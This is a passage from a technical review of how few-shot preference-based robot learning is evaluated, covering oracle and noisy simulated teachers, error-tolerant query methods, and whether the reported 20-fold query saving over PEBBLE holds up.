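The clearest benefit of labelling comparisons with the task's own reward is that experiments are easy to repeat. Hejna and Sadigh set budgets totalling 4,900 comparisons for their six Meta-World test tasks. They also ran the baseline without pretraining at 20 times those budgets, with five random seeds, which took up to 490,000 answers. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person would need between 408 and 681 hours to give that many answers. When a person answered, Hejna and Sadigh ran two seeds per method instead of five because collecting the answers took so long.

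An oracle teacher also lets experimenters check a policy against a known reward function. Christiano and colleagues point out that a policy learned from preferences that a reward function generated should score well on that function, ideally almost as well as a policy trained on it directly. When a person gives the preferences, nobody knows the function behind them. If the policy then performs badly, the reward model may have fitted the preferences poorly, or the person may have wanted something else. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason for using simulated teachers in *B-Pref*, although they also consider it unrealistic to test only with a perfect teacher.

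### What summed reward cannot test

Goals that have no reward function to sum can't be included in a test with an oracle teacher, yet they are the main reason to learn from people. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 answers from a person. They had no reward function for a backflip, so they could judge the result only by watching it.

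Even where a reward exists, it may omit something people care about. Hejna and Sadigh observe that a robot can solve Meta-World's door-closing task by slamming its arm into the door. The version 2 reward for this task gives 10 per time step once the door is within 5 centimetres of its target, and it has no term for force. A slam shuts the door sooner and so collects the 10 for more steps. The oracle teacher will therefore tend to prefer a slam to a gentle push, although someone with a glass door would prefer the push.

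A sum also ignores the order of events, except where the state itself records what happened earlier. For example, if the reward depends only on the present state and action, a sum can't express a preference for checking that a drawer is empty before closing it. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a simulated four-legged robot moving through a maze, where the person considered the direction it was heading but the scripted teacher did not. The paper reports that people and scripted teachers disagreed quite often, and concludes that tests with scripted teachers can mislead.

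People may also judge by the outcome, while the oracle teacher rewards partial progress, as in the drawer example above. Meta-World's window-closing reward can produce a stranger result because it uses the Hamacher product to combine the window's position with the gripper's distance from the handle. If a condition that is far from met has the value 0.1, a shut window with the gripper far away earns 1 out of 10, the same as an open window with the gripper on its handle. Most people would easily choose the shut window. The door-closing reward avoids this problem because a closed door earns the full 10 wherever the gripper is.

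In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot segments with each segment's total reward displayed above it. For one kind of comparison, most still preferred the segment with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. The group was small and the kind of comparison was selected, so this result can't be used to estimate how often people disagree with the oracle. It does show that people sometimes disagree deliberately, since the volunteers could see the totals.

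*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training could make people's answers fit a chosen rule. The two rules were the summed reward of a segment, which the oracle teacher uses, and regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Training people to judge by regret led to near-optimal learned policies more often than a control condition did, while training them to judge by summed reward led to comparatively poor ones. The oracle's rule may therefore be a poor choice even for people willing to follow it.

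These differences don't always make people worse teachers. On Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did significantly better than the oracle's. The instructions had asked people to prefer segments in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. Each human result came from a single run, so the exact ratios are uncertain. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found similar results with people and an oracle in most games. People did better in one game. They did clearly worse in three, partly because they rewarded intermediate steps to guide the program and so taught it the wrong goal.

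The choice of teacher can also change how methods compare. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), two methods performed similarly with human and scripted labels, but a third did much worse with the scripted ones. A method can therefore do better with human labels than with an oracle teacher, and results from the oracle may not show which method would work best with people.

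### The case for testing the algorithm alone

The strongest reason to use an oracle teacher is that it lets researchers test the algorithm without human error. If a method needs thousands of comparisons even when every answer is consistent, the cause must be the questions, the reward model or the policy's training, rather than careless teachers. Researchers can then change one part, repeat the run with the same teacher and see whether the result improves. They can also add errors by a known rule and measure their effect, as *B-Pref* does.

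*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways in which its oracle's labels differ from human ones: they are more detailed, more plentiful and free of noise. Few-shot tests already deal with the first two, since the teacher only picks a segment and the query budget limits the number of answers. Adding noise is the obvious way to address the third. People may also consistently want something other than the summed reward, a difference that the list omits and random errors can't reproduce.

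The argument is weaker for comparing a pretrained reward model with one trained from scratch. Both receive the same answers on the new task, but the pretrained model has already learned from 1.5 million labels based on reward functions by the same designers. It may have learned, for instance, that moving the gripper to a handle earns credit before anything opens. Pretraining would help less if the answers came from a person who cared only about whether the drawer was open.

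## Adding errors to the simulated teacher

A test with only an oracle teacher can't show how wrong answers affect adaptation. A noisy teacher uses the same ground-truth reward as the oracle but follows a rule for making errors, declaring ties or refusing to answer. The rule matters in few-shot adaptation because, with a budget of ten queries, one wrong answer is a tenth of the evidence about the new task.

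### The B-Pref teacher

Later studies often borrow their noisy teachers from *B-Pref*, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Given two segments A and B, the B-Pref teacher first checks whether the better one earns less total reward than a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$. If so, it skips the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. It then checks whether the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, and if so it declares a tie. Otherwise it draws an answer at random, preferring A with probability

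$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^A,a_t^A)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^A,a_t^A)\right)+\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\right)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of time steps in a segment, $\beta$ is the teacher's rationality and $\gamma$ is a discount on early steps. Finally, the teacher reverses the drawn answer with probability $\epsilon$.

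The simulated teacher is the oracle teacher when $\beta$ is infinite, $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0$ and both thresholds are zero. Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time to isolate its effect. They acknowledge that a single change may not match how real people behave.

| Teacher | Setting changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\beta=1$ | Makes more errors when the totals are close |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon=0.1$ | Reverses one answer in ten, whatever the question |
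| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |
| Skipping | $\delta_{\text{skip}}>0$ | Refuses to compare two poor segments |
| Tying | $\delta_{\text{equal}}>0$ | Calls similar totals equal |

The discount imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip best. In a 25-step segment with $\gamma=0.9$, the first step has only 8% of the last step's weight, and the last ten steps carry 70% of the total weight. This can reverse the teacher's preference. For example, if segment A earns 5, 4 and 3 over three steps and segment B earns 3, 4 and 4.8, A has the larger undiscounted sum, 12 against 11.8. With the discount, the sums are 10.65 for A and 10.83 for B, so the myopic teacher prefers B.

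Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so Lee and colleagues set the two thresholds at a tenth of the total reward that the current policy earns, on average, over the length of a segment. If the policy earns 2,000 in a 500-step episode, it earns 100 on average in a 25-step segment, so both thresholds are 10. The thresholds rise as the robot improves, so a difference that the teacher could judge early in training may count as a tie later.

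### Rationality depends on the scale of the reward

No such adjustment applies to $\beta$. Without a discount, the chance that the stochastic teacher picks the better segment is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two total rewards. Only the product $\beta\Delta$ matters.

| Difference in total reward | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ |
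|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 73.1% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 73.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same value of $\beta$ therefore produces very different teachers on different tasks. In DM Control's walking task, the reward is at most 1 per time step and B-Pref uses 50-step segments, so totals run from 0 to 50. Under Meta-World's version 2 rewards, a 25-step segment can earn up to 250. If two segments differ by 2% of the maximum, the difference is 1 on the walking task and 5 on Meta-World. A teacher with $\beta=1$ then answers correctly 73% of the time on the walking task and 99.3% of the time on Meta-World. If segment totals typically differ by hundreds, the same teacher makes almost no errors.

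Ren and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried this type of teacher on their running tasks with several values of $\beta$. Errors were rare because the two segments were usually easy to tell apart. Their error-tolerant method then did about as well as simpler ways of choosing questions, so the test showed little about how well it tolerates errors.

An evaluator can avoid this by choosing $\beta$ to produce a target error rate. For a teacher to be right 90% of the time when two segment totals differ by the median amount $\Delta$, $\beta$ should be $\ln 9/\Delta$, or about $2.2/\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 40, $\beta$ should be about 0.055.

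### What mistaken labels do to learning

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested two methods that learn each task from scratch, including PEBBLE, which Hejna and Sadigh later used as their baseline. The tests covered two walking tasks and Meta-World's Button Press and Sweep Into. In the benchmark's graphs, both methods did fairly well with the oracle, tying and skipping teachers, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones.

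*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later published results for PEBBLE with most of the same teachers. The table shows averages over five runs. The score on the walking task is the total reward for an episode, out of 1,000.

| Teacher | Walking task | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 100% |
| Tying | 931 | 100% |
| Skipping | 904 | 100% |
| Myopic | 763 | 99.8% |
| Mistaken, 10% errors | 749 | 93.1% |
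| Mistaken, 30% errors | 431 | 22.0% |

Cheng and colleagues say B-Pref shows that a 10% error rate can dramatically degrade performance. In their own results for these two tasks, the loss at that rate is milder, at 15% on the walking task and 7 percentage points on Button Press. Performance falls steeply between 10% and 30% errors, even though the runs with 30% errors had twice as many answers (1,000 instead of 500 on the walking task, and 20,000 instead of 10,000 on Button Press).

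Ties and skips did not hurt performance here and may have improved it. On a harder walking task with a four-legged robot, PEBBLE scored 743 with the tying teacher, 776 with the skipping teacher and 620 with the oracle. The oracle runs had a standard deviation of 194, so Cheng and colleagues' five runs are not conclusive on their own, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for this robot over ten runs.

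Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, treats surprising answers as probable mistakes. It leaves out answers that fit the reward model too poorly, using a threshold that changes during training, and reverses any answer to which the model gives a probability below 0.1%. Before the first question, it also trains the reward model to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so that the model doesn't start from random weights. With 30% errors, RIME scored 741 on the walking task and 80.0% on Button Press, far above PEBBLE.

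More answers can partly make up for errors. With 30% errors, RIME reached only 38.8% on Button Press with 10,000 answers, but 80.0% with 20,000. With 10% errors, it reached 99.9% with 10,000 answers. Raising the number of answers along with the error rate, as Cheng and colleagues did in their main comparison, therefore understates how much errors hurt performance.

A simpler remedy is label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 0.95 for the chosen segment instead of 1. Lee and colleagues found that it made only a marginal difference. In Cheng and colleagues' runs with 30% errors, it left PEBBLE's score on the walking task almost unchanged, at 425.

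Cheng and colleagues also tested three methods that extend PEBBLE to need fewer answers. Averaged over five error rates up to 30%, each method's results were worse than PEBBLE's on all six tasks. On Button Press, for example, they reached between 27% and 43%, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing efficiency makes methods depend too much on answer quality. Few-shot adaptation is also meant to reduce the number of answers needed, though in a different way, so its savings might also shrink when the teacher makes mistakes.

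Hejna and Sadigh's rule of training until the reward model agrees with 95% of the answers could make this worse. If a teacher gets 10% of its answers wrong, a model that has learned the true preferences agrees with only about 90%, so training continues until the model has fitted some of the mistakes. If pretraining has made the reward model confident about something that isn't true of the new task, a filter like RIME's may also discard or reverse the answers that would correct the model. Both effects are plausible, but these studies didn't measure them, because Hejna and Sadigh's simulated teacher made no errors and Cheng and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each task.

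### Ten answers from an unreliable teacher

Ren and colleagues tested adaptation with wrong answers. Their method, Adaptation with Noisy Oracle (ANOLE), infers a description of the new task rather than adapting a reward model. They used six families of simulated running tasks. The two-legged robot HalfCheetah runs forwards or backwards in one family and at a target speed in another. Walker2d, also two-legged, moves at a target speed. The four-legged Ant has three families, in which it runs forwards or backwards, in a given direction, or to a given place. The same random process generates the training and test tasks, so all the variation is parametric. The two forwards-or-backwards families contain only two possible tasks each.

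ANOLE describes each task with five numbers. It learns a policy and a predictor of which of two segments a teacher would prefer under a given description. The predictor is trained on error-free labels derived from the true rewards. For a new task, ANOLE samples candidate descriptions from the range covered in training. It then counts how many of the teacher's answers differ from the predictor's predictions under each candidate. After ten answers, the policy uses the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

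If the teacher never made mistakes, ANOLE could choose its questions by binary search, asking each time about a pair of segments on which half the remaining candidates disagree with the other half. A wrong answer would then eliminate the right candidate. ANOLE instead uses Berlekamp's volume, a quantity from the theory of communication over noisy channels. Suppose the teacher will answer $K$ questions with at most $E$ errors. After $k$ answers, a candidate with $e$ mismatches has volume

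$$\text{vol}=\sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e}\binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

A candidate's volume is the number of ways the remaining errors could fall among the remaining questions if that candidate were correct. A candidate with more than $E$ mismatches has volume zero. Berlekamp's volume is the sum of these volumes over all candidates.

Suppose the teacher answers three questions with at most one error, and the two candidates are "forwards" and "backwards". Each candidate starts with volume $1+3=4$, for a total of 8. Suppose the first answer favours "forwards". The volume of "forwards" is now $1+2=3$, because the teacher could answer both remaining questions correctly or make an error on either one. The volume of "backwards" is 1, because if it is right, the teacher has already made its one error and must answer the remaining questions correctly. The total has halved to 4. Ordinary binary search would have dropped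 "backwards" at this point. If the second answer also favours "forwards", the volume of "backwards" falls to zero. If it favours "backwards", each candidate has volume 1 and the third answer determines which is right.

For any question, the volumes left by its two possible answers add up to the current volume, so the best question splits it evenly. ANOLE approximates this by drawing 100 pairs of segments from stored behaviour and choosing the pair for which the larger of the two remaining volumes is smallest.

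Ten error-free answers can distinguish 1,024 candidates, but tolerating errors makes that number much smaller. With ten questions and two tolerated errors, each candidate starts with a volume of $1+10+45=56$. Ten halvings can divide the total volume by 1,024, so Ren and colleagues' formula gives a pool of $1{,}024/56$, rounded down to 18. Eighteen candidate directions for the Ant, spread evenly around a circle, would still be 20 degrees apart.

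In the main experiment, the simulator reversed each of the ten answers independently with probability 0.2. Ren and colleagues averaged eight runs and compared ANOLE with four baselines:

- Greedy binary search uses the same policy and predictor, but ignores any candidate with a mismatch when it chooses the next question.
- Random query also uses the same policy and predictor, but picks pairs at random.
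- PEARL, an earlier method for adapting policies, uses a network that reads the answers and outputs a task description.
- PEARL with augmentation trains that network on labels with 20% errors, to prepare it for the noisy teacher.

ANOLE did clearly better than greedy search and random questions. The three differ only in how they choose questions, so this is good evidence that Berlekamp's volume helped. Even random questions beat both versions of PEARL, including the one trained with the same error rate as the test.

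With no errors, greedy search did as well as ANOLE. With 20% errors, both did worse, but ANOLE's performance fell much less. Ren and colleagues repeated the test with error rates of 10% and 30% and found that ANOLE's advantage grew with the error rate. They present the simulated results as curves without a table, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

Part of ANOLE's loss follows from the arithmetic. The chance of more than two errors in ten answers at this error rate is

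$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{10}{j}\,0.2^{j}\,0.8^{10-j}=1-(0.107+0.268+0.302)\approx 0.32$$

| Error rate per answer | Average errors in ten answers | Chance of more than two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7% |
| 20% | 2 | 32% |
| 30% | 3 | 62% |

About one set of answers in three therefore violates the assumption behind the question rule. The correct candidate's volume can then fall to zero, so that it no longer affects which questions ANOLE selects. It can still be chosen at the end if the other candidates have more mismatches. The predictor's mistakes also count as mismatches, which leaves less tolerance for the teacher's errors.

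No rule for choosing questions could remove the problem entirely. A well-chosen question yields one bit of information if the answer is error-free, but at most 0.28 bits with a 20% error rate. Ten answers then provide at most 2.8 bits, enough to distinguish about seven equally likely tasks, but not 18. Performance can still be reasonable in families where tasks vary smoothly, because choosing a neighbour of the right candidate reduces it only slightly.

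Ren and colleagues also tried a teacher that always gets the first 20% of its answers wrong and the rest right. They designed it to mislead search methods, whose first questions usually carry the most information. With ten questions it makes two errors, the number ANOLE is built to tolerate, so this teacher fairly tests the effect of the errors' order but not of their number.

### Errors on close questions

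A simulated teacher whose errors are independent of the comparison is as likely to misjudge an open drawer against a shut one as two almost identical attempts at opening it. This is a suitable model of slips, such as pressing the wrong key, but difficulty also causes errors. When *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checked its simulated teacher against people, the answers became clearer and more accurate as the difference in reward grew.

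Their simulated teacher refuses to compare two segments if

$$\left|\sum_{t} r(s_t^A,a_t^A)-\sum_{t} r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\right|<\epsilon\,H\,\bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per time step in the recorded data. Mu and colleagues call $\epsilon$ the skip rate and set it to 0.5 or 0.7. Despite its name, it isn't the share of questions that the teacher skips. At 0.5, the two totals must differ by at least half of what an average segment earns, whereas B-Pref's tying teacher needs a difference of only a tenth. The B-Pref skipping teacher also works differently, since it refuses when both segments are poor, not when they are similar.

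Their method, CLARIFY, learns a map that places segments far apart if the teacher could tell them apart. It then favours questions about pairs of segments separated by distances at which clear answers have been common. The policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and does not practise the task. The table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, which picks questions by disagreement, at a skip rate of 0.5. The success rates are averages over six seeds, with 1,000 comparisons per task.

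| Task | Clear questions, CLARIFY | Clear questions, OPRL | Success, CLARIFY | Success, OPRL | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial Turn | 76% | 32% | 77.5% | 57.3% | 76.5% |
| Hammer | 63% | 13% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 72.0% |
| Sweep Into | 69% | 26% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 79.4% |

CLARIFY did best on most of the nine tasks at both skip rates. Peg insertion at a skip rate of 0.7 was an exception, where CLARIFY scored 23.0% and OPRL scored 23.8%.

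OPRL asked few clear questions, which is the important result for an evaluator. Hejna and Sadigh's method also chooses most of its questions by disagreement. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that choosing questions by uncertainty led to more ties than random choice on the four-legged walking task, but also to better policies. The remaining answers were apparently informative enough to compensate for the ties.

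Mu and colleagues' results offer only unreliable support for this, because the paper gives two different figures for its plain baseline on Dial Turn. The baseline has the same kind of reward model as OPRL but doesn't choose questions by disagreement. It asked more clear questions than OPRL, yet reached only 14.5% in the first table. A second table gives it 57.3% for the same task, skip rate and number of comparisons, which is the figure the first table gives for OPRL.

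A refusal is also much less harmful than a wrong answer. Suppose the teacher had to answer every question and guessed whenever it would have refused. On the Hammer task, 87% of OPRL's questions and 50% of the plain baseline's were unclear, so about 44% and 25% of the teacher's answers would be wrong, respectively. A teacher that made independent errors 10% of the time would give both methods the same error rate. The error rule can therefore change which method of choosing questions looks best.

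However, individual errors on close questions do less damage than errors on easy ones. For example, a robot might have a target speed of 1.5 metres per second. If the teacher compares speeds of 1.0 and 1.9 and wrongly prefers 1.0, the answer implies a target below 1.45, which is just under the true value. If it compares 0.5 and 1.5 and wrongly prefers 0.5, the answer implies a target below 1.0, which is much further off. This second question is easy, so the teacher will rarely get it wrong if its errors are tied to difficulty, but it can if its errors are independent.

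If two teachers have the same average error rate on randomly chosen pairs, a method that asks about close cases will probably still learn less from a fixed number of questions when the errors are tied to difficulty than when they are independent. With difficulty-tied errors, the method picks the questions the teacher is least reliable on, and a guess carries no information. With independent errors, every answer carries some information, and extra questions can average the errors out. However, a test for rare but complete failures, such as running the wrong way, may find more of them with independent errors.

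Neither RIME nor CLARIFY tests adaptation to new tasks, because both learn each task separately. ANOLE tests this, but only for new directions, speeds and places, and its main tests use independent errors. None of the three combines a new kind of task with errors that depend on how close the comparison is.

### What to report

An evaluator should report performance at several error rates, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, with the number of answers held constant. A single rate is not very informative, because performance can fall slowly at first and then steeply as errors increase, as it did for PEBBLE on Button Press. A rate near 40% is also worth including, since measured human error rates range from about 6% in Ren and colleagues' tests to nearly 40% in Cheng and colleagues'. The baseline without pretraining should be tested at the same rates, because errors may reduce its performance more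 or less than the pretrained model's and so raise or lower the query saving.

At least one error rule should depend on the difficulty of the question. The stochastic B-Pref teacher is suitable if the evaluator scales $\beta$ to the task's rewards. The report should give two error rates, one for random pairs of segments and one for the questions each method asked. If the two are nearly equal, either the method isn't asking about especially close cases or the rewards are so large that the teacher rarely errs.

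Researchers should also state whether the errors affect pretraining, adaptation or both. Independent errors in 1.5 million pretraining labels may largely average out, but errors at the same rate in ten or a hundred new answers may not.

Small budgets also need more repetitions. With ten answers and a 20% error rate, 11% of runs contain no errors and 12% contain four or more, so two methods can score differently by chance alone. If the simulated teacher reverses its answers at the same positions for both methods, for example the third and the eighth, both get the same number of errors in each run, which makes the comparison fairer.

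## Counting the queries saved

Hejna and Sadigh report a 20-fold reduction in queries relative to PEBBLE on Meta-World. An oracle teacher gave all the answers, so teacher error does not affect that figure. The figure does depend on which budgets they compared, which labels they counted and how they ran the baseline.

### The budgets behind the factor of 20

The table compares the few-shot budgets with those Lee and colleagues list in the original PEBBLE paper. Hejna and Sadigh describe the few-shot budgets as a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum.

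| Test task | Few-shot budget | 20 times that budget | Budgets in the PEBBLE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 | Not tested |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | Not tested |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 | Not tested |
| Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 to 50,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 25,000 to 50,000 |
| Total | 4,900 | 98,000 | |

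Only three of the six tasks appear in both papers. Lee and colleagues list budgets for groups of tasks, so the exact maximum for each task is slightly uncertain. Button Press and Sweep Into fit the description if their maximums were 10,000 and 50,000. Drawer Open doesn't fit, because a twentieth of 25,000 is 1,250 and a twentieth of 50,000 is 2,500. Elsewhere in their paper, Hejna and Sadigh say that PEBBLE needs 25,000 queries to open a drawer, which would make the factor 25 on that task.

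These mismatches do little harm to the experiment, because Hejna and Sadigh also ran PEBBLE themselves at 20 times each of their budgets. But the mismatches mean that the factor isn't a straightforward comparison with published results.

### What the runs showed

Each method had five random seeds per task.

| Method | Pretrained reward model | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC on the true reward | No | None | Reference for good performance |
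| Few-shot method | Yes | Full few-shot budget | Matched SAC on every task except Button Press |
| Few-shot method | Yes | Half the few-shot budget | Almost as good on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into |
| Init | Yes | Full few-shot budget | Generally better than PEBBLE, worse than the few-shot method |
| PEBBLE | No | Full few-shot budget | Learned no meaningful policy |
| PEBBLE | No | 20 times the few-shot budget | About level with the few-shot method |

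Comparisons with Init, the variant that never resets its weights, separate two sources of the gain. Init and PEBBLE update the reward model in the same way but start from different weights, so Init's lead over PEBBLE comes from pretraining. The few-shot method and Init start from the same weights, so the gap between them comes from resetting and re-adapting after each session. These comparisons don't show whether the pretraining tasks had to be related to the test task. Testing that would require a control pretrained on unrelated tasks.

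For the last comparison, Hejna and Sadigh say in the text that the few-shot method is level with PEBBLE at the larger budget, but in a figure caption they call it clearly better. They show the results as learning curves, so the size of any difference is hard to judge.

The factor of 20 is least supported on Button Press, where the few-shot method fell short of SAC with 500 comparisons. Cheng and colleagues later reached 100% success on this task using PEBBLE with 10,000 error-free answers. The set-ups differ, but nobody has shown that 500 comparisons can replace 10,000 on Button Press if the target is full success.

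### Why a fixed ratio doesn't measure the saving

Query saving is the ratio between the numbers of comparisons that two methods need for equal final performance. If $N(\tau)$ is the smallest budget with which a method reaches success rate $\tau$, the saving is

$$S(\tau)=\frac{N_{\text{baseline}}(\tau)}{N_{\text{few-shot}}(\tau)}$$

Hejna and Sadigh fixed the ratio of the budgets at 20 and compared success rates. They didn't search for the smallest budget each method needs. On Window Close, their method succeeded with 200 comparisons and did nearly as well with 100. PEBBLE failed with 200 and succeeded with 4,000, so its smallest sufficient budget is between the two. The saving would be 4 if PEBBLE needs 400 comparisons and the few-shot method needs 100, but 80 if PEBBLE needs all 4,000 and the few-shot method needs only 50. The runs show that the saving on this task is more than about 2,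 but not whether it is 20.

PEBBLE would need more than 20 times as many queries to match the few-shot method's success rate on any task where it did worse even with the larger budget. The factor of 20 could therefore be too low as well as too high.

To measure the saving, an evaluator has to choose a target success rate, run both methods at a series of query budgets, and find the smallest budget at which each method reaches the target. The success rates below are invented.

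| Comparisons | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 2% |
| 100 | 84% | 5% |
| 200 | 96% | 11% |
| 400 | 97% | 42% |
| 800 | 97% | 83% |
| 1,600 | 98% | 92% |
| 3,200 | 98% | 96% |

For a target of 80% success, the pretrained model needs 100 comparisons and the other model needs 800, an eightfold saving. For a target of 95%, they need 200 and 3,200, a sixteenfold saving. Because the saving depends on the target, a report has to give both. Each budget is double the one before, so the smallest sufficient budgets are known only to within a factor of 2, and the true saving at 80% could be anywhere from fourfold to sixteenfold.

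Lee and colleagues adopted part of this approach in *B-Pref*, measuring efficiency by comparing performance across several maximum budgets. *B-Pref* doesn't report the queries saved at a fixed target, but the saving could be calculated from such curves.

The amount of practice also has to stay comparable when the budget changes. Hejna and Sadigh handled this well by multiplying the number of answers per session by 20 and keeping the number of sessions the same. On Window Close, both methods had 25 sessions, with 8 answers per session for the few-shot method and 160 for PEBBLE. If they had added sessions instead, PEBBLE would still have been receiving answers after 2.5 million time steps, and its results would have reflected extra practice as well as extra answers.

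### Adding the pretraining labels

The factor of 20 includes only comparisons on the new tasks. Over the six tasks, the few-shot method used 4,900 and PEBBLE used 98,000, so the few-shot method saved 93,100, or about 15,500 per task. Including the 1.5 million simulated labels used in pretraining, the few-shot method used about 15 times as many labels as PEBBLE.

The pretrained model can serve further tasks, so the labels may pay off eventually. If pretraining uses $P$ labels and each new task needs $A$ comparisons with the pretrained model and $B$ without it, the two approaches break even after

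$$K=\frac{P}{B-A}=\frac{1{,}500{,}000}{15{,}517}\approx 97\ \text{tasks}$$

Even after 1,000 new tasks, the total number of queries would be only about 7 times smaller than PEBBLE's. This factor approaches 20 as the number of tasks grows.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every label costs the same, whether a program or a person provides it.
- Future tasks need as many comparisons, on average, as these six. Sweep Into alone supplies half of the total saving. If all new tasks were like Sweep Into, pretraining would pay off after 32 tasks, but if they were like Window Close it would take 395.
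- PEBBLE needs the whole of its larger budget. If half were enough, the break-even point would rise to about 204 tasks.
- Pretraining needs all 1.5 million labels. Hejna and Sadigh varied the budget on the new task but not the amount of pretraining data, and a much smaller set might do nearly as well.
- The same pretrained model keeps working for all the later tasks, which have to use the same robot and the same format for states and actions.

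The first assumption is the easiest to challenge. Simulated labels cost almost nothing and can be reused for every later task. If a simulated label costs a hundredth as much as a person's answer, the 1.5 million labels cost as much as 15,000 answers, and an average task saves enough answers to make up for that. Hejna and Sadigh also limit their claim to "online feedback", meaning answers given while the robot learns the new task, so they are correct to leave out the pretraining labels by that measure.

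However, somebody has to write the reward functions before labels can be simulated. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate the average saving on a new task is 13 to 22 hours of a person's time. If writing and testing ten kinds of reward function takes longer than that, the time saved on the first new task won't make up for the work, although a few more tasks probably would.

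If people taught the earlier tasks by answering comparison queries, however, 1.5 million answers would take 1,250 to 2,083 hours at the contractors' pace, and the break-even figure of 97 tasks would apply in full. A report should therefore state the number of pretraining labels, who or what supplied them, and what had to exist before they could be supplied. A combined total would hide the difference between answers from people and answers that a computer calculates in microseconds.

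### Whether the baseline had a fair chance

The saving also shrinks if the baseline could have done better. Hejna and Sadigh changed several of PEBBLE's settings.

| Setting | Original PEBBLE on Meta-World | Hejna and Sadigh's version |
|---|---|---|
| Segment length | 10 time steps | 25 time steps |
| Sweep Into, answers per session | 128 every 4,800 steps | 400 every 5,000 steps at the larger budget |
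| Exploration before the first question | 10,000 steps | None |
| Reward training stops at | 97% agreement in the released code, or a fixed number of passes | 95% agreement |

The longer segments probably helped the baseline. Hejna and Sadigh found that longer segments and more frequent sessions improved PEBBLE as well as their own method, and Lee and colleagues used 25-step segments and sessions every 5,000 steps for PEBBLE in *B-Pref*. However, a comparison of two 25-step segments shows the teacher 2.5 times as much behaviour as a comparison of two 10-step segments, so the number of comparisons is not directly comparable between papers that use different segment lengths.

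On Sweep Into, the new schedule delivered 50,000 answers within 625,000 time steps, whereas the original set-up would have spread them over nearly 1.9 million. PEBBLE therefore received no answers about behaviour that appeared later in training. This may not matter much, because Lee and colleagues saw no large gain in most environments when they moved answers towards the start or end of training in *B-Pref*, although those changes were milder.

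Dropping exploration is more questionable, because it is one of PEBBLE's two main components. In the original method, the robot starts by practising reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first questions show more varied behaviour. Hejna and Sadigh removed this step from all methods after finding that it made little difference in manipulation tasks. Their reason is plausible, because random behaviour seldom includes grasping a particular handle. But a pretrained reward model can guide the robot towards objects from the start, whereas PEBBLE has no replacement for the missing step. An evaluator should run the baseline both as published and with the shared settings, and use the better result.

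Tuning can bias a comparison in the same way. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tuned every method's settings separately for each environment. If researchers try 30 settings for a new method and two for the baseline, some of the reported saving will come from the extra tuning. Readers could judge this effect if researchers reported how many settings they tried for each method.

PEBBLE was also not the strongest method available without earlier-task data. *SURF* (2022) adds two ways to get more from each answer without further queries to the teacher. The reward model labels extra pairs of segments and trains on those labels if its confidence is above a threshold, 99% or 99.9% depending on the task. SURF also cuts shorter pieces out of each labelled pair, on the assumption that the teacher's preference still holds for them.

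With equal budgets, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks in that paper and matched SAC on four. On Window Open, it matched SAC with 400 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. Hejna and Sadigh cite SURF but didn't run it. If a better baseline needed only a sixth of PEBBLE's larger budgets on their tasks, the saving would fall from 20 to 3.3, and the break-even point would rise to nearly 800 tasks. This is a rough guess based on one task. SURF's additions can be applied to most methods that learn from comparisons, so they might also improve the pretrained model, and a fair test would add them to both it and the baseline.

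Newer baselines are even harder to beat. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced QPA, which selects queries only from the robot's most recent behaviour. With the same number of queries, QPA outperformed both PEBBLE and SURF on three Meta-World tasks, including Door Unlock and Drawer Open from Hejna and Sadigh's test set.

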